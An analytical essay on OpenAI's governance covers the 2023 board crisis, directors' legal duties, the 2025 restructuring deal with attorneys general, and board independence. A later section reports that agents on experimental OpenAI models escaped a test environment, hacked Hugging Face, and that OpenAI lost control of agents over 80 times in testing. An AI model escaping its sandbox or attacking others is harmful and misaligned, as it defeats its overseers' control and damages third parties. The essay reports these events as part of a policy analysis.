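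The claim about legal power is the easiest to accept. OpenAI conceded it in its summary of the WilmerHale review, and nobody has shown that the directors broke a bylaw. But their power was over who held which office. They could appoint Shear chief executive but could not make anyone work for him. Microsoft owned the computers on which OpenAI trained its models and already had rights to use much of OpenAI's technology. "Full legal power" is accurate in the sense that no one could overrule the board, but misleading if it suggests that the board controlled everything OpenAI needed to operate.

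### Whether the board acted for its mission

In its announcement, the board accused Altman of a lack of candor and did not mention danger. Shear said after taking over that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. A less flattering explanation is that two of the four directors who voted against him had a personal grievance. Altman had reduced Sutskever's role that October and, if Toner is right, was trying to remove her from the board.

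The directors reply that the chief executive's honesty mattered to the mission. They worked part-time and depended on him for most of what they knew about the company. "We did not have a high degree of confidence that we were informed," McCauley testified, according to Courthouse News, and she expected the stakes to get much higher. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's side, told the jury that selecting and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important part of a nonprofit board's job. Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said that if this was true, a board could not accept it, even if the model turned out to be safe.

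Schizer's view is persuasive even though Musk paid for it. In the lab with the hidden flaw, independent directors can stop the launch only if somebody tells them about the flaw. If the chief executive habitually shades the truth, the directors have a safety reason to replace him before any particular flaw exists. Sutskever and Toner may also have been angry at him, but that would not weaken the reason.

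So the board probably did act for its mission, at least in part. Many employees had joined because of the same mission, but the board never explained to them how firing Altman served it. They were given only one sentence about his candor, and OpenAI's chief operating officer told them in a memo that the firing was not a response to malfeasance.

### Who reversed the decision, and why

A lot of money was at stake. Staff were weeks away from being able to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and Thrive, Sequoia Capital, Tiger Global and Microsoft all reportedly wanted Altman back. McCauley testified that the board reversed course once employees sided with Altman and Microsoft worked to restore the status quo, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

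The investors could not have done this alone. None of them could vote on the board's membership, and angry messages were unlikely to achieve much with directors who held no shares. But the staff had something the board needed. Microsoft's offer made their threat to leave much more believable, because hundreds of them could go together and keep working with one another. The theory of superstakeholders fits the facts well on this point.

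It is a weaker explanation of why people signed. Murati distrusted Altman but wanted him to stay. She testified that she had pressed the directors for a fuller explanation and feared that the company would collapse. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) reports that she said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly. Sutskever had spent a year building the case for removal. According to The Journal's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk*, he told the court he changed sides because he believed the company would otherwise "have been destroyed". He called his reversal "a Hail Mary". Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, signed the letter because she expected her colleagues to end up at Microsoft otherwise, and she thought Microsoft would care less about safety.

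All three held or could expect valuable stakes in OpenAI, and they may have misjudged their own motives. But Campbell's reason would also have applied to someone with no stake. Toner gave a mixed explanation in the TED interview. She said employees heard that they had two options, Altman's return or the end of the company. She said some were looking forward to the share sale, some loved their team and their work, and many were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against people.

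The letter alone is not enough to distinguish these motives. If the share sale had been the main motive, employees with a lot to sell should have signed more often than those with little. But only about 25 people did not sign, so both groups must have signed at very similar rates. OpenAI had hired a large part of its staff within the previous year, and many of these newcomers could have sold little or nothing in the coming sale. This is some evidence against the share sale as the main motive, but not against money in general, because newcomers also had grants that would be worth a lot if OpenAI survived. Social pressure makes the motives even harder to distinguish, because not signing is conspicuous once most colleagues have signed.

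It is therefore true that people with money at stake reversed the decision, but almost everyone at OpenAI had money at stake, so this would be true even if they had all acted out of loyalty. It is safer to say that the staff reversed the decision for several reasons, including money, and that the board's silence strengthened the other reasons.

### The directors could have refused

After Friday the board had four members: D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner and Sutskever. When Sutskever changed sides, the other three were still a majority. No shareholder could remove them, and nobody else could appoint their successors. They could have ignored the letter and kept Shear. Altman told a court, under questioning by his own lawyer, that the outgoing board had fired him, rehired him and appointed the new board.

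In an interview that December, which Robison (2023) covered, Toner said a company lawyer had warned the directors that they could be in breach of their fiduciary duties if OpenAI fell apart. She regarded this as an attempt to intimidate her, and answered that the directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission. When executives told the board that the company's destruction would be contrary to that mission, she reportedly replied that it could be consistent with it. The remark made her notorious, but it is a fairly ordinary thing to say about a charity. A charity that exists to make AI go well has no duty to keep one particular company alive if the company is making things worse.

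The directors may have given in because they concluded that refusing would do little for the mission. If most of the staff had left, the same researchers would have built the same systems at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could dismiss anyone, and the nonprofit would have kept only its principles, its name and some computer files. A director who cared only about the mission could reasonably prefer a compromise. In that case, the pressure changed the consequences of the directors' choice, but incentives did not corrupt them, and their protection from those incentives worked as intended.

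The directors were responding to an untested threat that employees would leave for Microsoft. The signatories had said only that they "may choose to resign". If hundreds of researchers had gone to Microsoft, their stakes in OpenAI would have lost most of their value and the tender offer would have fallen through. Microsoft said it would match their pay, but it is unclear what that would have meant for stakes in a company valued at $86 billion. Employees who cared mainly about money therefore had a strong reason to sign the letter but a weaker one to resign, at least while the company might still be saved. Those acting from loyalty might have left anyway. The directors had to guess, over a weekend and with little sleep, which kind of employee they were dealing with.

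The directors' formal power also affected the terms of Altman's return. Altman had wanted everyone who voted against him to leave, but D'Angelo stayed. Altman and Brockman stayed off the board, and Altman had to accept an investigation. At an ordinary startup where investors elect most of the directors, the investors could have replaced the board, but OpenAI's investors had to bargain with it.

These concessions did not last. Altman was a director again within four months, and the investigation produced no public report. According to The Mendocino Voice, Campbell testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those who had left. The structure did have some effect, since it gave the directors a veto over the settlement, but they obtained rather little with it.

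### What a better-prepared board could have done

Appointing Murati as interim chief executive was the directors' most obvious mistake. They told her only the night before they fired Altman. They had reason to think she was an ally, since by Sutskever's account she had supplied most of the screenshots in his document, but by Sunday she was working for Altman's return. Toner later testified that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and did not realize that she was the wind. Toner may be right about Murati's influence, but the board should have found out before appointing her whether she would defend the decision to the staff.

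The directors also had dozens of pages of evidence but published only one sentence. They had reason to be cautious, since much of the material came from executives who feared retaliation, and a detailed accusation could have led to a lawsuit. But they could have shown the evidence in confidence to a few senior researchers whom the staff trusted, or prepared a short list of incidents that did not identify their sources. The examples Toner gave six months later, such as the Startup Fund, would have made sense to anyone at OpenAI without exposing a witness.

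A company can sometimes lose its chief executive without explaining why, but a board that expects a fight needs to give people a reason to support it. In November 2026 Jensen Huang left Nvidia after 33 years as chief executive, and the company gave no reason, according to 中国企业家杂志, which compares the case with OpenAI's. Nvidia made its chief financial officer interim chief executive and began looking for a successor. It announced Huang's departure as a resignation, and he was not calling employees to try to get his job back.

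Toner has said that the directors told almost nobody in advance because they believed that if Altman got any hint of the plan, he would do everything he could to undermine the board before it could act. This left them with a bad choice between acting without allies and recruiting people who might warn him. Altman's behavior over the weekend after the firing suggests that they were right about him.

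Most of the other remedies have the same difficulty. The board could have suspended Altman while investigators prepared an independent account to show the staff, but that would have given him weeks to organize. It could have filled the three vacancies with people whom investors and engineers respected, but Altman and Brockman would have had a say in choosing them, and four votes would no longer have been enough on a full board. Or it could have waited until the share sale closed, when employees would have had their money and less reason to panic. But then investors would have bought at $86 billion while the directors were privately planning to fire the chief executive those investors were relying on, which is hard to reconcile with a complaint about candor.

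Before the firing, the four directors could have asked one another what each would do if most of the staff threatened to leave. This would have taken little effort and required no outsiders. In an interview with Clearer Thinking, Toner described how a group that always seeks consensus can hide disagreement, because members come to see a counted vote as antisocial. She did not say that this had happened at OpenAI. But Sutskever, who was prepared to fire Altman on Friday, was unwilling to risk the company on Monday, and a frank conversation might have revealed that in advance. If it had, the directors could have postponed the firing or agreed privately on the least they would accept in return for backing down.

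The board can fairly be criticized for poor execution, but this was partly related to the design. The board had two insiders it could not consult, three empty seats and no staff of its own. A more skillful group might have held out longer, though it would still have needed the cooperation of several hundred people who liked their chief executive and stood to make a lot of money soon.

### How far one case goes

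The episode refutes Altman's assurance of June 2023, at least as most listeners would have understood it. This one case is enough to show that a board's legal right to fire the chief executive does not by itself make him answerable to it.

One failed attempt is far too little evidence to show that boards never prevail. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a chance from very few trials, adds one to the successes and two to the attempts. If you had no idea beforehand how often a board like OpenAI's would win a fight with its chief executive, and you count 2023 as one attempt and one failure, the rule gives the next attempt a one in three chance of success. That is discouraging for anyone relying on a board, but well above zero. The estimate also rests on the doubtful assumption that the next attempt would resemble the last.

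There is reason to think it would not. In 2023 almost every circumstance favored Altman: the staff were nearly unanimous, a rich partner was willing to employ all of them, and a share sale was imminent. The directors were also trying to remove a popular chief executive, which is the hardest thing a board can do. In the lab with the hidden flaw, the board would only have to delay a launch by two months, and it may be able to do that even if it is too weak to remove a popular chief executive. Few employees would leave over a delay, and some would probably be relieved.

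On the other hand, a chief executive who knows that the board cannot remove him has less reason to accept the delay or to tell the directors about the flaw. If executives learned from the events of 2023 that boards cannot remove them, the damage goes beyond the one decision that the staff reversed, because boards would know too little about some launches to question them.

A case in which the staff were divided would be more informative. If a board fired a chief executive or blocked a launch, explained why, and half the engineers agreed, its formal powers might well decide the outcome. OpenAI's directors never found out whether their employees would have split this way, because they did not give them an argument for the firing that they could debate.

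## What directors must put first, and who can hold them to it

In 2023, Toner told a company lawyer that the duty of OpenAI's directors was to the mission. She had the stronger argument, because they sat on the board of a nonprofit. The directors' duty would be less clear today, because most of OpenAI's directors also sit on the board of the business and owe it a separate duty.

A duty also needs someone with the right to enforce it, because directors risk little more than embarrassment if nobody can take them to court for neglecting it.

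### Three duties compared

| | Ordinary company | Public benefit corporation | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What directors must put first | The corporation and its stockholders | No single interest: they balance returns, affected people and the stated benefit | The charitable purpose |
| Who can sue them | Stockholders | Stockholders with a large enough holding | The attorney general, fellow directors and occasionally someone with a special interest |
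| When a judge may overrule them | They had a conflict of interest, acted in bad faith or failed to inform themselves | The same, or no sensible person would have approved the decision | The same, or the decision clearly threatens the charitable purpose |

Stockholders of an ordinary company usually sue on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company. They seldom win a suit over a business decision, but the directors' duty to them becomes much stricter when someone offers to buy the company. In Boston 25 News, Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, gives the example of Twitter. Its directors might have thought Elon Musk the wrong person to run a public forum, but he offered so much more than their advisers' valuation that refusing would have breached their duties. The directors of a PBC could have weighed the public's interest against the price.

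Members of the public cannot sue a PBC for neglecting the public benefit, because Delaware's statute says that directors owe them no duty on account of it. Only stockholders can enforce the balancing requirement, and they need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price, 2% of the company was worth more than $20 billion, but since the listing about 24,000 shares have been enough.

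Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter against OpenAI's restructuring, objected that only stockholders can sue a public benefit corporation's directors over how they balance profit against other interests, and that stockholders have a financial reason to favor profit. That is true of most stockholders, but a charity or a worried investor could now buy $2 million of Anthropic stock and sue for more caution.

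Winning a lawsuit against directors would be much harder. The statute treats directors as having done their duty if they were informed and disinterested and at least some sensible people would approve of their decision. Almost any carefully considered decision to launch or not to launch would pass this test. The PBC form therefore protects directors who want to put safety first, but puts little pressure on directors who don't.

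The leading Delaware case on nonprofits is *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a dispute over a family foundation. The state's supreme court held that the people who control a charity have a special duty to advance its purpose and protect its assets. It also held that judges should not second-guess a charity's directors on matters of judgment any more than they would a business's directors. The open letter's signatories stress that this deference has a limit, and that a transaction that clearly threatens the charity's purpose is not binding even if disinterested directors approved it.

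A charity's beneficiaries generally cannot sue either, so the attorney general sues on their behalf. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity", so an official elected only by Delaware voters represents them all.

### A profitable, lawful and somewhat risky release

Suppose a lab's testers estimate a 2% chance that a new model will help someone carry out a cyberattack that does $10 billion in damage. Two more months of work would remove the danger but cost $100 million in lost profit. No law forbids launching now. If the attack happened, the company would pay for $1 billion of the damage and other people would bear the rest.

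Launching now would earn the company $100 million at an expected cost to it of $20 million (2% of $1 billion), for a net gain to its stockholders of $80 million. The expected cost to everyone is $200 million, so society would lose $100 million on net, leaving aside what customers would gain from having the model sooner.

The directors of an ordinary company may consider the $20 million. They may consider harm to other people only so far as it would end up hurting stockholders, for example through lost customers or harsher regulation. A judge would almost certainly let them delay the launch on those grounds. But they cannot safely write in the minutes that they are choosing to delay even though it is bad for stockholders in the long run. If they launched and the attack followed, stockholders could sue over the damage to the company, but they would probably have to show that the directors had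 ignored the warning in bad faith. The victims might sue the company for carelessness, but not on the grounds that its directors had put the wrong interests first.

A PBC's directors may count the full $200 million and delay, or decide that the $100 million matters more and launch. A stockholder with enough shares could object to either choice but would probably lose, provided the directors had read the testers' report and had no conflict of interest.

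A nonprofit's directors can consider the $100 million only for what it would do for the mission. They cannot launch to spare investors a loss. They can launch because the money would pay for safety research, or because a delay would lose customers to a more reckless rival, though someone who mainly wanted the profit could give the same reasons.

An attorney general who later objected would have to show that the directors had used the mission as a pretext, which would be difficult without good minutes. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain therefore asked the attorneys general to require records, made at the time, of how OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee reached its important decisions. This modest request would probably do more for enforcement than a stricter definition of the duty.

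### The plan to end nonprofit control

Under the structure OpenAI adopted in 2019, the nonprofit's duty covered everything the business did. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, came before their financial stake. Only a minority of directors could hold such a stake, and those directors could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. In May 2023 Altman told Congress that this structure "ensures" OpenAI "remains focused on" its long-term mission.

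In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it wanted to replace most of this structure. A new public benefit corporation would run the business. The nonprofit would own shares in the corporation and spend its money on health care, education and science, but would have no special say over AI. OpenAI said the existing structure didn't let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". Investors had also made some of their money conditional on a simpler structure. The newsletter Obsolete put the amount OpenAI might have had to repay at $26.6 billion.

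Ten former OpenAI employees, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Hart and Zingales, the economists who described amoral drift, were among those who signed the open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in April 2025. They pointed out that the board could already consider investors' interests whenever doing so served the mission, and lacked only permission to favor investors at the mission's expense.

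They also argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control, because money could not buy it the same influence over AI elsewhere. Their analogy was a charity for safe nuclear technology that sells its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works.

OpenAI's best reply was that a nonprofit that cannot raise money will not be at the frontier, where it can influence how AI turns out. This is a serious argument, but it only works if the world is better off with OpenAI at the frontier than with its competitors there alone. The signatories doubted that, partly because OpenAI had broken its promise to give 20% of its computing power to a safety team. They added that OpenAI was proposing to give up the nonprofit's duty to humanity, which was the main thing that set it apart from its competitors.

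On May 5, 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The business would still become a PBC, and the limits on investors' profits would still be removed. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, says the reversal followed "engagement and prompting" by her and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta.

OpenAI may also have had its own reason to retreat. That February, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting powers to fend off a takeover by Musk. If most of the nonprofit's directors are loyal to the business, as the campaign observed, their control mainly protects the company's leaders from its largest investors. The attorneys general probably deserve much, but not necessarily all, of the credit for the retreat.

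They kept negotiating until October. In September they wrote to the board about reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides, and warned that they would enforce the charitable mission's requirement to deploy AI safely. Meanwhile, OpenAI executives were telling the Wall Street Journal that the company might leave California if it didn't get its way. Altman later said he had assured Bonta that OpenAI would not leave if it was sued.

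### What OpenAI agreed to

The California Department of Justice (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit on October 27, 2025. Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day, subject to similar conditions. Three parts of the memorandum matter most.

The most important rule is that on safety and security matters, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". This replaces the balancing duty of an ordinary PBC with something close to the duty of a nonprofit director. The rule is in the company's charter, so changing it takes more than a board vote. The rule is also unusual, and a stockholder who lost money because of a safety decision might argue that a charter cannot override the balancing that Delaware's PBC statute requires.

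Another part lists changes that OpenAI Group cannot make without the Foundation's written approval. These include selling the company, rewriting its public benefit, amending its governance guidelines, and creating new shares that vote on directors (with an exception for some acquisitions). The approvals protect the Foundation from investors, but they are a weaker check on the Foundation's own directors, because most of them would be both requesting and granting approval.

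The notice requirement partly addresses this weakness. The Foundation must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a cut in its power to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general cannot veto the change, but he can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, and the 21 days do not start until he has all the material facts. Any dispute goes to a court in San Francisco, and three weeks is long enough for a well-prepared office to ask a judge to intervene.

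Most of what OpenAI does needs neither approval nor notice, so it matters what counts as "safety and security". The memorandum does not define the term, beyond including everything the Safety and Security Committee decides, and the committee's powers depend partly on an unpublished document from September 2024. The campaign regretted that the mission-only rule did not explicitly cover lobbying, where OpenAI's commercial interests may conflict with the public's.

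A feature that keeps lonely teenagers talking to a chatbot is another hard case. Directors must ignore the revenue it brings in if they call it a safety issue, but can weigh that revenue against the harm if they call it a product decision. Directors who care about the revenue therefore have a reason to define safety narrowly.

In the example of the risky release, the testers have reported a danger, so safety is clearly at issue. OpenAI Group's directors would have to disregard the stockholders' loss of the $100 million. They could still argue, as a nonprofit's directors could, that the mission needs the money or needs OpenAI to stay ahead.

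They could also argue that the launch itself serves the mission, because the mission is broader than safety. Altman and the company's chief scientist have written that the safer future is one "where power is broadly distributed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A director who sincerely believed this could see a wide release as a safety measure.

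The wording of the mission matters here. In *OpenAI Report Card*, critics grading the company a year after the deal complained that it had removed safety from its mission statement. OpenAI's tax filings used to describe its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", but a later filing omits "safely".

OpenAI's change to how it describes itself did not release its directors from a legal duty, because the memorandum holds them to the wording in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. The 2020 version, as quoted in the open letter, gave the purpose as ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", without the word "safely". The more lasting problem is that a director may accept some danger in exchange for some benefit and still comply with the mission's wording.

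### What the nonprofit gave up

The October terms were much better for the nonprofit than the December 2024 plan. They were worse than what it had before:

| | 2019 structure | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the mission outranks profit | In every decision | In safety and security decisions |
| The nonprofit's control | Ran the business | Appoints the directors, and approves safety decisions and certain major changes |
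| Artificial general intelligence | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern, and outside Microsoft's rights | No separate right for the nonprofit, and Microsoft's exclusion has ended |
| Promise to stop competing with a safer project that nears AGI first, and help it | In the Charter | Still in the Charter, but not in the certificate that legally binds the business |
| What the attorneys general can oversee | Everything the nonprofit controlled | The nonprofit's remaining powers and the 2025 commitments |

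The nonprofit also lost its claim to profits above the old cap, and it is no longer the only body that can remove the business's directors. Two-thirds of the stockholders can do so too, though they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

The nonprofit's loss of control over artificial general intelligence is the change hardest to reconcile with OpenAI's history. The business was originally meant to pay for such a system, which the nonprofit would then govern for everyone's benefit. The nonprofit could have decided not to sell it at all. Now the Foundation can object to a release on safety grounds. But if the system is safe and the question is who should benefit from it, the directors of OpenAI Group can weigh humanity's interest against their stockholders'.

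How much the nonprofit lost in practice is less certain. Its control had not prevented a series of scandals, as Obsolete pointed out, and in 2023 its board could not enforce its most important decision. The attorneys general had broad powers over the old structure but no regular occasion to use them. Under the memorandum, members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior people from the business must be available every quarter. OpenAI Group must also report publicly each year on its progress toward the mission. Narrower powers could be worth more than the old ones if they are used regularly.

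The memorandum also requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training in the duties they owe to each. Outside lawyers and OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer give the training, so one of the trainers works for the company whose interests the directors are learning to set aside.

### Who can take the directors to court

Musk came closest to testing in court whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. He had given the nonprofit tens of millions of dollars and accused them of abandoning the mission he had funded. On May 18, 2026, the jury found that he had sued too late. A statute of limitations bars an old claim regardless of its merits, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the leaders had done anything wrong. It isn't evidence that the restructuring was proper, or that Musk would have won if he had sued in time.

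According to Obsolete, the judge indicated that she could have blocked the restructuring if Musk had standing, the legal right to bring the claim. Few people are likely to have a stronger case for standing than a founding donor. Members of the public have no standing to enforce OpenAI's mission merely because it is meant to benefit humanity, however badly the directors neglect it.

That leaves the attorneys general, whose charity offices are usually small and have many other organizations to watch. Jennings hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to review this one transaction, and the work took more than a year. California can charge the Foundation for experts only when they review changes that require notice, and must pay for everyday supervision itself. According to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, Bonta is adding AI expertise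 to his office through a new oversight program.

Attorneys general are also politicians. Baker (2026) reported in *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* that a new group linked to the AI industry paid for a burst of advertising in 2026 in the Democratic primary for Delaware attorney general. The attorney general speaks for all of humanity in dealing with OpenAI but has to win elections in Delaware, so industry money could affect how the office treats the company, though it doesn't prove that an official will be lenient.

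Public enforcement changed the outcome of OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. The original plan would have given the nonprofit no more say than any other minority shareholder. Without going to court, the attorneys general secured a nonprofit that appoints the board, a rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions, and a committee that can halt a release. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025) attributes these concessions to a year and a half of investigation and negotiation. The campaign against the restructuring agreed that the result was a substantial improvement, but still considered the restructuring contrary to the mission.

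Obsolete was more critical, arguing that OpenAI and its investors got most of what they wanted from officials who could have blocked the deal. I think both judgments are fair because they use different baselines.

The officials were also in an unusually strong bargaining position in 2025, because OpenAI needed them not to object to the deal and had investors waiting. Now that the deal has closed, an attorney general who wants more from OpenAI may have to sue.

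### California's case against OpenAI

The first serious test of this came within a year. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks at OpenAI. Delaware's justice department has also served a subpoena, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026).

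On November 16 Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs of their escape in the weeks before. Bonta also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to order changes in how the company operates and make it give up any profits from the practices he calls dangerous.

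OpenAI replied that every major lab faces this problem and that Bonta was singling it out. It said it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with his office. But Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If he is right, the regular meetings promised in the memorandum have not given him the information he needs to judge whether OpenAI is keeping its commitments.

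Bonta brought the case under California's statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to any business, including one with an ordinary board and an ordinary duty to its stockholders. To win, he doesn't need to show what OpenAI's directors put first or whether they betrayed a charitable mission.

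## Independent and expert directors

Because judges defer so much to directors, a lot depends on who the directors are. Companies often reassure the public that most of their directors are "independent". Stock exchanges define that word fairly narrowly, and their definition has little to do with safety.

### What the exchanges check

The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq both require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Boards decide whether a director has a relationship that would interfere with their judgment, but some ties disqualify a director automatically. Nasdaq disqualifies anyone who has worked for the company in the past three years, or who has received more than $120,000 from it in a year for anything except board service. It also disqualifies executives of firms that do a lot of business with the company, which usually means payments of more than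 5% of the recipient's revenue. If a lab has revenue of $20 billion, a bank could buy $1 billion of AI services from it every year and the bank's chief executive could still be an independent director of the lab.

Owning the company's stock does not by itself disqualify a director under the stock exchanges' independence test. The exchanges designed the test to protect shareholders from executives who overpay themselves or hide bad news, and a director with a large stake has a strong reason to stop that. But that director also has a reason to vote against giving up profit for safety.

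An AI company's directors need some qualities that stock exchanges don't test for. They have to be willing to defy the chief executive and able to accept a fall in the share price. Some also have to understand the technical risks. It is hard to find one person with all these qualities.

Suppose one director of the lab with the hidden flaw is a professor of machine learning who worked there until four years ago, kept her stock and still has dinner with the chief executive. She could well pass Nasdaq's independence test. She is also the only director who would see at once from the engineer's report that a quick patch won't work, but a delay would cost her money and embarrass her friend.

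Suppose the lab replaces her with a retired judge who owns no stock and has never met the chief executive. The judge would happily vote for a delay if it was needed, but he has to ask somebody whether the flaw is serious, and the obvious person is the chief executive. He therefore relies on the man he supervises for every technical judgment. A venture capitalist who owned a tenth of the lab would have a different weakness. She might fire the chief executive without hesitation, but she would hate to lose two months of sales to a delay.

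Most people who understand frontier AI have worked for the companies that build it, invested in them or taken research funding from them. A lab could look for the rare exceptions, or it could appoint both an expert with such ties, such as a professor, and an independent director without technical expertise, such as a judge, and make sure both see the engineer's report.

### Nine people on two boards

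The OpenAI Foundation has eleven directors, and nine of them also sit on the board of OpenAI Group. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and Paul Christiano.

OpenAI's *Our structure* says the two boards share directors to keep the mission and commercial success advancing together and "to avoid fragmented governance". This reasoning has some merit. The directors who fired Altman in 2023 felt badly informed about the business, and a Foundation board that never met its managers would be worse off. Two boards with no shared members might also spend their time fighting.

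But directors can know what the business is doing without having a vote on its board. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lets Kolter attend all of OpenAI Group's board and committee meetings and receive the information its directors regularly get. Christiano is a non-voting observer there too. If this works for the two people most responsible for safety, it could work for several of the other directors, who would then owe a duty only to the mission.

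Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, part of a coalition that opposed the restructuring, told Route Fifty, in *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), that there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest here". The basic conflict is that nine of the OpenAI Foundation's directors would supervise themselves, because they would also be directors of the business. If they approved a launch as directors of the business, they would have to change their minds to oppose it as directors of the charity. The law allows for that, since their duties in the two roles differ, but people seldom like to admit that a decision they just made was wrong.

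The two outsiders matter most when the nine disagree. Suppose the nine vote five to four for a launch, and each of them takes the same position on the Foundation's board. The four dissenters, Kolter and Christiano would make six votes out of eleven, enough for the Foundation to start replacing the directors who voted to launch. Before Christiano joined, the same split would have produced a tie. If only three of the nine dissented, the Foundation would support the launch by six votes to five. (The Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release does not depend on this arithmetic.)

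### The second Foundation-only director

OpenAI had promised California that within a year of the restructuring "at least one current NFP director", besides Kolter, would serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI said this director would "transition" to that role, which suggests that someone on both boards would leave the business's board. Instead, the Foundation recruited Christiano. According to Delaware News (2025), Delaware's version of the condition requires two Foundation-only directors within the year, and his appointment clearly meets it. OpenAI Report Card, which is hostile to the company, accepts that the appointment also met California's condition.

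The choice still made some difference. The Foundation had eight directors at the time of the deal, so moving one of them off the business's board would have left two of the eight (25%) with no second duty. The Foundation then added two people to both boards in July 2026 and Christiano in September, which would have lowered that share to two of eleven (18%).

Few people are better qualified than Christiano to judge technical risk. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and worked on testing frontier models for the US government. In its announcement, the OpenAI Foundation said its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

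In a personal statement published the day he joined, Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, but warned that the numbers were subjective. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. The statement is good evidence that he can disagree with the company in public, but weaker evidence of what he will do in a private meeting when ten colleagues want to launch.

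OpenAI Report Card calls the appointment more of a public relations move than proactive governance, since it came about six weeks before the deadline and during an uproar over the Hugging Face attack. That may be true, but a director appointed for publicity has the same vote as any other. *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (Financial News, 2026) reports another complaint, that AI companies hire officials to influence regulation. Christiano remains a senior adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from anything involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal deals with the conflict of interest, but it means the government loses one of its best evaluators.

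### Customers, suppliers and bankers

The two directors who joined in July were David Vélez, founder and chief executive of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the financial company BNY. The OpenAI Foundation praised their record of combining innovation with "disciplined governance". Asianet Newsable linked the appointments to OpenAI's preparations for a stock market listing and reported that Vince would chair the audit committee.

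A company about to sell shares to the public does need directors who can read its accounts. Vince was also chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, and few other jobs in business involve stopping colleagues from doing profitable things. That experience may transfer quite well to asking whether managers have tested a model properly, but it will be less useful for judging their answer, because banks can estimate most of their risks from decades of losses and an AI lab has almost no such record.

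Both men's companies are prominent OpenAI customers, profiled on its website, as the lawyers' campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out. I doubt this matters much financially, because neither bank depends on OpenAI and both could buy from a rival. But it may affect the men's outlook, since a customer notices a delayed product more readily than a danger the delay averted.

Stakes in OpenAI's suppliers and partners are a more serious matter. Drawing largely on documents from Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI Report Card lists several:

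| Director | Outside interest | Its dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Shares in the chipmaker Cerebras | A $20 billion contract, signed about two months after the deal with California |
| Sam Altman | About $1.7 billion of the fusion company Helion | Talks about buying power |
| Adam D'Angelo | Shares in Cerebras | The same $20 billion contract |
| Bret Taylor | Chief executive of the AI company Sierra | An OpenAI "Frontier Partner" |

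A director who is independent of the chief executive may still have a financial interest in the company's growth. D'Angelo voted to fire Altman in 2023, so he can hardly be called beholden to him. But he owns part of a company that gains when OpenAI buys more chips, which it does when it grows faster.

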